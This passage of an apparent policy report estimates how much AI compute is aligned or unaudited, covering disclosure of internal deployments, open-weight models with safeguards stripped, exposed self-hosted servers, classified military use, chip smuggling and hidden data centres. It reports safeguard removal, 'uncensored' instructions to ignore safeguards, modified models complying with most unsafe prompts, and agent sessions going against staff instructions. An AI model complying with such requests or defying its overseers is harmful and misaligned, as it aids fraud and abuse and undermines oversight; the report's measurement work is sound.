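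Developers must report to regulators more than once, which narrows the gap between assessments. California and New York require quarterly summaries, and Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools. Under all three sets of rules, though, the developer decides what counts as a significant change. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes slightly every day. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report.

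Quarterly reports may also be too slow. Anthropic trained three new models in about four months. If that pace is typical, a report could describe a model that staff have already replaced.

None of the three regimes does much to close the information gap. California and New York ask for summaries but not the underlying test data, and give regulators no independent way to verify the summaries. New York will require large developers to register, so regulators will know whom to question but not which systems those developers run. California instead protects employees who report concerns. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights, but regulators would first have to know there was something to ask for.

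A developer could also comply while committing to little. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complaining that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Even full compliance with the state laws wouldn't produce an aligned rate, because the laws require reporting on catastrophic risk but not on how often agents do as they are told. The quarterly summaries they require are also confidential, so the AI use described in them would remain unaudited.

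### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of disclosures. It counts a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use the model.

| Category | Examples of disclosures |
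|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research; the proportion of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Safeguards in place; how the developer tested them; results of tests for misalignment |
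| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which behaviours worry the developer and how it plans to respond |

The share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models would help most in estimating the size of this category. Developers would report it as an average over the month before publication, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens. Outsiders would also need to know how much of the developer's compute goes to internal inference before they could calculate these models' share of the total. If internal inference took 15 percent of a company's compute and 60 percent of that ran on internally deployed models, those models would account for 9 percent of the total.

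The proposal is also unclear about what to compare. Charnock and colleagues' definition includes public models that do sensitive internal work, but their explanation contrasts internally deployed models with public ones. A developer whose engineers use the same Claude model as its customers could report a proportion near 100 percent under the definition and near zero under the explanation.

Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: the behaviours that developers watch for and how they plan to respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The inference figure is not among them. These priorities make sense for judging risk with little burden on the companies, but the inference figure and the results of misalignment tests would be more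 useful for estimating the share of AI compute that is aligned.

One objection to disclosure is that it could reveal trade secrets. Competitors could infer from a sudden shift of compute that a large training run had begun, or learn from usage details how a company does its research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish rounded or general figures, delay publishing sensitive ones, and give the details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

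Security is harder, because a precise account of the safeguards could help someone defeat them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general descriptions and share the specifics through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries. They also note that a company can explain how it trains models to behave well without exposing the systems that catch violations.

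Disclosure might also make developers race. If one company revealed that it was moving most of its compute to internal research, others might feel they had to follow. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures private where publishing them could set off a race. McCandlish gave the same reason for redacting METR's report, so this concern already limits what outsiders learn.

Private disclosure answers all three objections but doesn't improve the public estimate. A compromise would be to publish the result and withhold the details. For example, the statement "Outside evaluators found that 3 percent of randomly chosen sessions went against staff instructions" reveals little about a company's research or safeguards, and it provides the number needed to estimate how much AI compute is aligned.

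Companies may have reasons other than secrecy to avoid producing that number. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking closely at their own practices, and that outsiders can't easily verify a developer's report. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can later hold published claims against the company. This deterrent works best for claims that can eventually be proved false. A figure for internal misalignment would be hard to disprove unless the developer had kept the transcripts and let someone else read them.

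## Open-weight models with safeguards removed

AI developers keep records of what their own agents do, though they rarely share these records with outsiders. A self-hosted model may leave no record outside its user's computer. Thousands of open-weight models with their safety training removed are on public websites, so researchers can count and test them, but it is much harder to find out how much people use them.

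### Counting modified models

The most detailed count of open-weight models with safeguards removed is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, for repositories (pages that hold the files for a model or dataset) that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and also went through everything from 15 accounts known for publishing such models. The company then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates.

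| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Combinations of modified models with others | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

The copies are mostly compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one account's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, and the other originals average just under two each. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. 10a Labs argues that deleting an original therefore does little to reduce the supply. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs says copies of them are still circulating.

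Production also sped up after new software automated the work in late 2025, from about 89 published originals a month to about 338.

10a Labs then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. It classed 411, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37 percent of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 percent.

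The 25 percent figure is a share of published programs, and the share of use may be very different, because a fraud tool with ten users and a chatbot with 10,000 each count once.

10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. If GPT-5 wrongly accepted 10 percent of the 12,360 repositories it kept, it counted about 1,200 too many. If it also wrongly rejected 20 percent of the other 5,367, it missed about 1,100, and the two errors nearly cancel. The search also left out private repositories and other websites, including the Chinese model library ModelScope.

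### Why an earlier count differs

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025, including both originals and copies. The comparable figure from 10a Labs is therefore about 12,200, which includes combined models, rather than its count of 3,471 originals.

Timing explains part of the remaining gap. Sokhansanj's data stop six months earlier, before the jump in production, although they also include models from 2023. Both studies found that the same account hosted the most repositories. Sokhansanj counted 1,593 repositories there, and 10a Labs counted 2,905 copies by March 2026.

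The search terms also differ. Sokhansanj's included "roleplay", which can match models made for interactive fiction whose safeguards are intact. He kept only language models but didn't check each one for missing safeguards. 10a Labs tried to check its candidates with GPT-5 and threw out 30 percent of them. Sokhansanj's total may therefore contain more false matches.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models modified by one particular method to remove their safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024.

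### How modified models respond

Sokhansanj also tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or election disinformation. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. The article's September 2025 preprint gave 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and 10a Labs cites the 74.1 percent figure.

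GPT-5 judged whether each response complied, counting partial answers as compliance. Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses himself and agreed with GPT-5 on 99.7 percent of them. That is good evidence that GPT-5 applied his standard consistently, though other people might define compliance differently. Smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. The difference between modified and unmodified models was largest for prompts that asked for harmful instructions, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent.

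The prompts this test labels "unsafe" include some about Chinese rules on social stability, and people elsewhere may see nothing wrong with answering them. The rate of compliance with unsafe prompts therefore depends partly on which public's wishes determine what counts as unsafe.

A high compliance rate doesn't mean that most of a model's work is harmful, because users may ask mostly harmless questions. Let *s* be the fraction of requests that are unsafe. If the model handles every harmless request well, and the public wants it to refuse every unsafe one, then

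aligned fraction = 1 − *s* × compliance rate

| Unsafe requests (*s*) | Aligned fraction, modified models | Aligned fraction, unmodified models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent |
| 25 percent | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 percent | 83 percent |

Nobody has measured *s*, the share of requests that are unsafe. It is probably higher for modified models, because people who want harmful help have a reason to look for them. But the invented example in the section on unaudited use, which put the aligned fraction of modified models between zero and 0.30, looks too pessimistic. If these models comply with 80 percent of unsafe requests, the aligned fraction would be 0.30 or lower only if at least seven out of eight requests were unsafe, and there is no evidence of that.

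The test also suggests a floor of 20 percent, because these models would fail to comply with that share of requests even if every request were unsafe. But a user can rephrase a request until the model answers, so an estimator who wants a safe range should still use zero to one.

If alignment is judged by users' wishes instead, modified models rank higher than unmodified ones. Modified models complied with 80 percent of the unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. About 3 percent of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the modifications did only limited damage to their ability to answer.

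### Why repositories and downloads don't measure use

Many published models attract little interest, so counting repositories doesn't measure how much the models are used. According to 10a Labs, one family of modified models powers 30 percent of the applications it found. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, months before the jump in new models. 10a Labs attributes the rise in applications to software that made existing models easier to install.

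Download counts reflect use more closely than repository counts do. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads for the repositories he counted, though about a tenth of those repositories had no download data. Repositories with signs of compression made up 47.5 percent of the total but only 10.1 percent of the downloads, so counting repositories gives far too much weight to compressed copies.

Download counts still don't measure how many people use a model or how much they use it. One person might download a model once and run it all day for a year. Another might rent a new cloud machine every morning, download the same model, ask it one question and shut the machine down, which adds up to 365 downloads a year and almost no use. A company that hosts a model for thousands of customers may download it only once.

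Automated software also inflates download counts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They found that old models had implausibly many downloads because software kept fetching them. One widely used program downloaded a small, outdated model every time its developers ran their tests. To limit such effects, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

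Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads equal about 2 percent of those 2.2 billion. The comparison is rough because the 2.2 billion counts at most one download per user per day, while the 43.1 million comes from Hugging Face's public figures, which have no such limit. The 2.2 billion also includes many models that don't generate text, so the share among language models could be higher than 2 percent. One ordinary model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the repositories in Sokhansanj's count combined.

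### Servers exposed to the internet

Scans of the internet give more direct evidence of self-hosting. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some owners make it reachable from the internet, where scanners can find it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30 percent of them were in China.

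Far fewer servers were reachable at any one time. The scans detected 36 percent of the servers only once, while 13 percent, or about 23,000, accounted for 76 percent of the 7.23 million detections. Those persistent servers averaged about 240 detections each, which would be consistent with roughly daily scans. If the scans were daily, about 25,000 servers were reachable on an average day.

Most of this is probably ordinary self-hosting. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, but these families include modified versions, so the family names don't show which servers ran modified models. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" instructions to ignore the model's safeguards. It considers this a minimum because it could see only some servers' instructions. The figure is evidence that some self-hosters want fewer restrictions, but it doesn't measure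 how many use modified models, because those servers may have been running unmodified models and a modified model doesn't need such instructions.

Exposed servers also make it harder to say whose wishes count. A stranger who finds one can send it requests while the owner pays for the electricity. If the stranger uses it to write spam, the model does what its user wants but not what the owner or the public wants. Nearly half of the servers ran models that can call other software, so a stranger might also be able to make those models take actions.

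### Open-weight models on a commercial platform

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of different models, publishes usage data in tokens. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic and found that open-weight models handled about a third of usage by late 2025. They had each request's token count but not its text, so the data don't show how well the models behaved.

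*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that open-weight models handled about 48 percent of tokens, but puts their share of spending at about 15 percent. Weighting use by economic value instead of tokens would therefore give these models about a third as much weight.

These figures are weak evidence about modified models. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025 and found one uncensored model among 529. The traffic also goes to models hosted by companies rather than by users, and those companies can, in principle, inspect the requests.

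OpenRouter's traffic may not represent even ordinary open-weight use. Aubakirova and colleagues consider it representative because OpenRouter has millions of users worldwide. Longpre and colleagues disagree because its model selection and user base are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that aren't available through other commercial services. Their objection seems strong for estimates of self-hosting, since people who run models on their own machines don't need OpenRouter.

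### From servers to compute

Eight billion parameters is a typical size for a self-hosted model. Sokhansanj found that it was the most common size among modified models, and SentinelLABS found models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 26 percent of exposed servers, more than any other size range. At two operations per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token.

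SentinelLABS didn't record which chips the servers had. A generous assumption is that each had an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card in 2025, which is rated at roughly 840 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.42 H100e. All 175,108 servers together would have had about 74,000 H100e, just under 0.5 percent of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025, or 0.7 percent of the narrower estimate of 10.5 million for language models. The 23,000 persistent servers alone would have had less than 10,000 H100e, or 0.06 percent of the 16 million.

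Many of the servers probably had weaker hardware, so the true capacity could be much lower. An 8-billion-parameter model in the most common compressed format needs only about 5 gigabytes of memory, and much cheaper cards have that much. But SentinelLABS reports that large cloud companies hosted about a third of the servers, and some of these could have had data centre chips. If each of those servers had one H100 instead of a gaming card, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e, or 0.7 percent of the world total.

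The servers would use little of their computing capacity. If each one ran an 8-billion-parameter model and produced 150 tokens a second, day and night, for one user at a time, it would perform 2.4 trillion operations a second. That is only 0.3 percent of the card's rated speed, because the card spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Data centres avoid much of this waste by answering many users at once. About 2,100 H100s running at 10 percent of their rated speed could do the work of all 175,108 servers.

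OpenRouter's figures give a similarly small estimate. The ten developers with the most open-weight traffic accounted for 33.8 trillion tokens over about 13 months, or roughly 1 million tokens a second. If the average model used 40 billion parameters per token, about 400 H100s running at 10 percent of their rated speed could have handled this traffic. Even at 1 percent of rated speed, about 4,000 would have been enough.

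### Use that the scan misses

The 74,000 H100e figure covers only servers the scan could detect. Most self-hosters have no reason to open their machines to the internet, so private servers probably outnumber exposed ones, but nobody knows by how much. The following scenarios assume ten private servers for every exposed one, all with the same gaming card.

| Scenario | Capacity (H100e) | Share of 16 million H100e |
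|---|---|---|
| Persistent exposed servers only | 9,800 | 0.06 percent |
| All exposed servers | 74,000 | 0.5 percent |
| All exposed and private servers | 820,000 | 5 percent |
| Modified models only, if 2 percent of all the servers run them | 16,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Modified models only, if 20 percent of all the servers run them | 160,000 | 1 percent |

The 2 percent in the fourth row comes from the download comparison, and the 20 percent is a high-end guess. The table also assumes that every server is devoted to AI, although people use gaming cards for other things and leave them idle for much of the day. Epoch AI's world total excludes gaming cards, so a consistent estimate would add them to the total as well as to the category, which lowers the share in the largest scenario only from 5.1 to 4.9 percent.

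The table leaves out modified models on rented cloud chips. Larger models often need cloud chips because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 35 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, and the RTX 5090 has only 32. It also needs nearly nine times as many operations per token as an 8-billion-parameter model. Cloud companies know who rents their chips but may not know which models their customers run. In principle, a large part of the 7 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures don't account for could be running modified models.

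Cost makes it unlikely that private customers and small businesses run modified models on as much as 1 percent of the world's operating compute, or 160,000 H100e. At the $1.70 an hour used to estimate OpenAI's compute, renting one H100e for a year costs about $15,000, so renting 160,000 would cost $2.4 billion a year. Private customers and small businesses spending that much would probably attract attention. A government could spend it unnoticed, but that would count as undisclosed state use.

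Modified models therefore probably used less than 1 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and perhaps closer to 0.1 percent, far below the 5 percent in the earlier invented example. Even if they used 1 percent and nothing is assumed about how they behave, they would widen the range for the aligned share by at most one percentage point.

The share of tokens would be larger, because small models need less compute per token. An 8-billion-parameter model can produce 25 tokens with the operations a 200-billion-parameter model needs for one. If modified 8-billion-parameter models accounted for 0.1 percent of inference operations and 200-billion-parameter models for the rest, the modified models would produce about 2.4 percent of all tokens.

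The estimate should count ordinary self-hosted models separately from modified ones. Their safeguards are intact, but their use is also unaudited, and they make up most of the 5 percent in the largest scenario. Leaving them out would make *u* too low, while grouping them with modified models would let evidence about the modified ones make all self-hosting look worse than it probably is.

### Benefits and misuse

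People have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. NPR quotes the head of an AI security company saying such models help with catching criminals and with cybersecurity research, and a counterterrorism researcher saying police could use them to simulate attacks. Ordinary models also refuse some harmless requests. For example, a commercial chatbot might refuse to discuss the plot of a novel about a poisoning.

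Some supporters of removing safeguards make a political argument. The developer of a tool that removes them told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in existing power structures. This is a serious objection to letting a few companies set the rules for everyone, but a less convincing reason to remove all the safeguards, since a user who dislikes one company's rules on politics doesn't need a model that also helps with fraud.

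Many of the benefits of open weights don't depend on removing safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) lists better access, transparency and reproducibility among these benefits. A hospital can also keep patient records private by running an unmodified model on its own servers.

The main argument against modified models is that nobody can supervise them. A commercial provider can notice that a customer is planning a fraud, close the account and strengthen its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that people run themselves.

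Most of the public evidence of misuse is anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed, possibly falsely, to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. It also reports that a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls was told about software for removing safeguards. Criminals also sell services built on modified models, which the next section covers.

The evidence is stronger for images. The November 2025 update reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sokhansanj excluded image generators from his count, and 10a Labs studied language models. An estimate based on their figures would therefore omit one of the clearest harms from modified open-weight models. The effect on the estimated share of compute would not show how serious that omission is.

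Safeguards on commercial products also fail. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test complied with almost a fifth of the unsafe prompts. The 61-point difference between the modified and unmodified models is therefore a better measure of the effect of removing safeguards than the modified models' 80 percent compliance rate. This difference measures only how often the models comply. Whether an answer leads to harm depends on what the user could have found elsewhere and whether the model's information is correct.

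Developers could make safeguards harder to remove, but the November 2025 update describes the available methods as immature. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. This may work better for complex subjects such as weapons development than for offensive text, which a model can produce without specialised knowledge.

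### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm a modified model can do also depends on how capable the original was. The November 2025 update said that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap had shrunk. By mid-2026, estimates of the gap ranged from 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models may therefore be as capable as closed models were at some point between late 2025 and autumn 2026. According to NPR, security researchers think the gap still helps defenders, because companies can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them with open models.

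The gap is wider for models that people run at home. The strongest open-weight models are usually too large for a single gaming card. In 10a Labs' study, 41 percent of the repositories held models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model of that size is enough for a fraudster who only needs persuasive messages. Someone who wants help with a difficult cyberattack would probably want a much larger model, which would require several expensive cards or rented chips.

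## Undisclosed state and criminal use

Governments and criminal groups also run AI that outsiders can't examine, and they rarely publish how much computing it uses. Outsiders can still put some limits on the amount. A state that hides a large cluster needs chips and electricity, which can leave traces in trade records and on the power grid. Criminals have to pay for computing or steal it, so their income limits how much they can use.

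### Classified use in the United States

The US military acknowledges running AI on secret networks but says little about what it uses the AI for. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced deals to put models from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and four other companies on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies, including Oracle. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the approval covers networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports it wasn't clear how the department would use the tools.

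Anthropic's Claude was on such networks earlier. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, lists its reported uses as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish replacing it.

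All of this belongs in the undisclosed category, even though the contracts are public, because outsiders can't see how the models behave on those networks. Outside tests of the commercial versions don't establish this either, since the models tuned for military use that Vincent mentions may behave differently.

The computing involved appears modest, judging by the known contracts. Harris and Cho report that four companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. If all four contracts reached that ceiling within a year and all the money went to computing at $1.70 an hour per H100e, the $800 million would rent about 54,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025. This estimate excludes the 2026 agreements, whose announcement gives no value, and any chips that agencies own.

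The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), many more than a secret network is likely to have. In September the department opened versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). If each of them processed 100,000 tokens a day, and one H100 handled 500 tokens a second, they would need about 7,000 H100e. Chat alone would therefore use a negligible share of the world's compute, though agents that work all day could use far more.

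KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 military AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets or process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

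The GAO asked officials about their procedures and didn't measure how often the systems did what people wanted, so these projects remain unaudited in the sense used here. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, the review is a reason not to assume that military AI is as well supervised as commercial AI.

Information may also be getting scarcer. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name in autumn 2026 on President Trump's orders. Vincent (2026) reports that experts want the renamed office to publish the kind of information its predecessor did (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

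The choice of whose wishes count is also unusually important in military use. Anthropic had asked for its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If a model carried out such surveillance as an agency instructed, the work would be aligned with the agency's wishes but not with the developer's policy, and perhaps not with the public's wishes.

OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons systems or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An estimator could use those terms as a standard, but only someone with access to the classified logs could check whether the military follows them.

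### Chinese military use

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers and procurement records. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen of the army's procurement notices from that year mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

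These records show that the Chinese military wants language models and experiments with them, but not how many systems it has put into service or how much compute those systems use. A tender can fail, and a research prototype may run on a single server.

### Smuggled chips

US export rules restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, but smugglers have brought in many banned ones. No official record shows where these chips went, so counting them is an unreliable way to measure secret state computing.

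*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington research centre CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS modelled smuggling through shell companies that re-export small batches, and through working cloud providers, set up by smugglers as fronts, that buy chips in bulk and re-export some of them. CNAS also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of roughly 100,000 H100s, but it calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

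Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. One starts with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 280,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

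Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. Suppose half of the alleged 280,000 H100e reached China. If public cases account for a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 560,000. It falls to 175,000 if they account for 80 percent and rises to 1.4 million if they account for 10 percent. Epoch AI's central guess is close to a quarter, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, but AI chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

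The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists' reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Epoch AI adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, then combines the two methods' results.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
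| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, allegations only | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, dealers only | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between the three organisations is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built its figure on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. An error by CNAS could therefore affect all three.

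Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same computing power per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. But some of these may be the same chips as in the allegations, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

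Smuggling changes who has the chips but doesn't add to the world total, because Nvidia's sales figures already count them. The earlier breakdown gave Chinese companies about 0.8 million operating H100e and left about 7 million unallocated. If four-fifths of the 660,000 smuggled H100e were operating, the same proportion as for all chips sold, the Chinese figure would rise by about 0.5 million to about 1.3 million, and the unallocated remainder would fall by the same amount. Epoch AI's ownership data have included smuggled chips since 30 April 2026.

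Counts of smuggled chips do not measure state use either. One of the largest known orders, 2,400 H100s for $120 million, went to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. But C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. The count comes from only six months of public records, and 56 chips are too few to show much about where the hundreds of thousands of others went.

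Secret state use could also exceed what smuggled chips alone would allow, because a Chinese agency could run its models on legally imported Nvidia chips or on Huawei chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing unless sellers have to identify their customers.

### How much computing a state could hide

Electricity use puts a limit on hidden compute that doesn't depend on tracing chip sales. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 implies about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. At that ratio, a hidden site with 1 percent of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide, or 160,000 H100e, would draw roughly 180 megawatts (MW), plus power for cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, so a site using those older chips would draw about 210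 MW.

A load of 180 MW is about what 150,000 households use, at the ratio that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) applies to xAI's Colossus. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could find sites of different sizes.

| Site size (H100e) | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
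|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The evidence comes from one test, in which a program that searched satellite images found every known data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A 180 MW site is 18 times larger than that 10 MW threshold, so a state would struggle to hide one that looked like a normal data centre.

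The possibility of concealment weakens this conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult but can't rule it out. A site could be underground or look like a factory, and it could run without grid power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state with that technology might power a hidden cluster itself, though it would still have to release the heat somewhere.

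Observers also have to tell AI sites apart from other large users of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing up to 500 MW. A state could describe its AI cluster as a cryptocurrency mine. A site can also be visible to satellites without anyone having identified it. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only about 15 percent of the world's AI chips, because it looked for the largest ones.

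Chip supply gives a looser upper bound. Of about 20.2 million H100e sold, Epoch AI's data attribute 15.7 million to named owners and 1.1 million to China as a whole. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about 1 million H100e unaccounted for. A secret cluster built entirely from untraced chips could then hold at most about 5 percent of the compute sold. That is far more than anyone has evidence for, but it is a safer bound for an estimator who doesn't want to rely on satellites.

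### Dispersed and shared sites

A state could divide 160,000 H100e among 18 sites of 10 MW, or among 1,600 containers that look like ordinary commercial equipment. Dispersal suits inference especially well because a few chips at one site can answer each request. Training a large model needs fast connections between chips, so the electricity argument is stronger against secret training than against secret use of a finished model.

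More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of 18 sites had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, and the chances were independent, all of them would stay hidden only 15 percent of the time. With 160 smaller sites, the odds would be only slightly better even if each had a 99 percent chance. More sites need more staff, suppliers and deliveries, any of which could leak. But dispersal hides a programme's size better than its existence, because outsiders who find one site still don't know how many others there are.

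Data centres with many tenants are a bigger problem. A 1-gigawatt campus could hold 900,000 H100e, and an agency could rent 160,000 of them while the rest served shops, banks and chatbots. Satellite images would show the campus and the grid operator would record its electricity use, but neither would reveal the agency's share. The agency could also rent through a front company to hide its identity from the cloud company. The electricity limit therefore applies only to secret buildings, not to secret work in known data centres.

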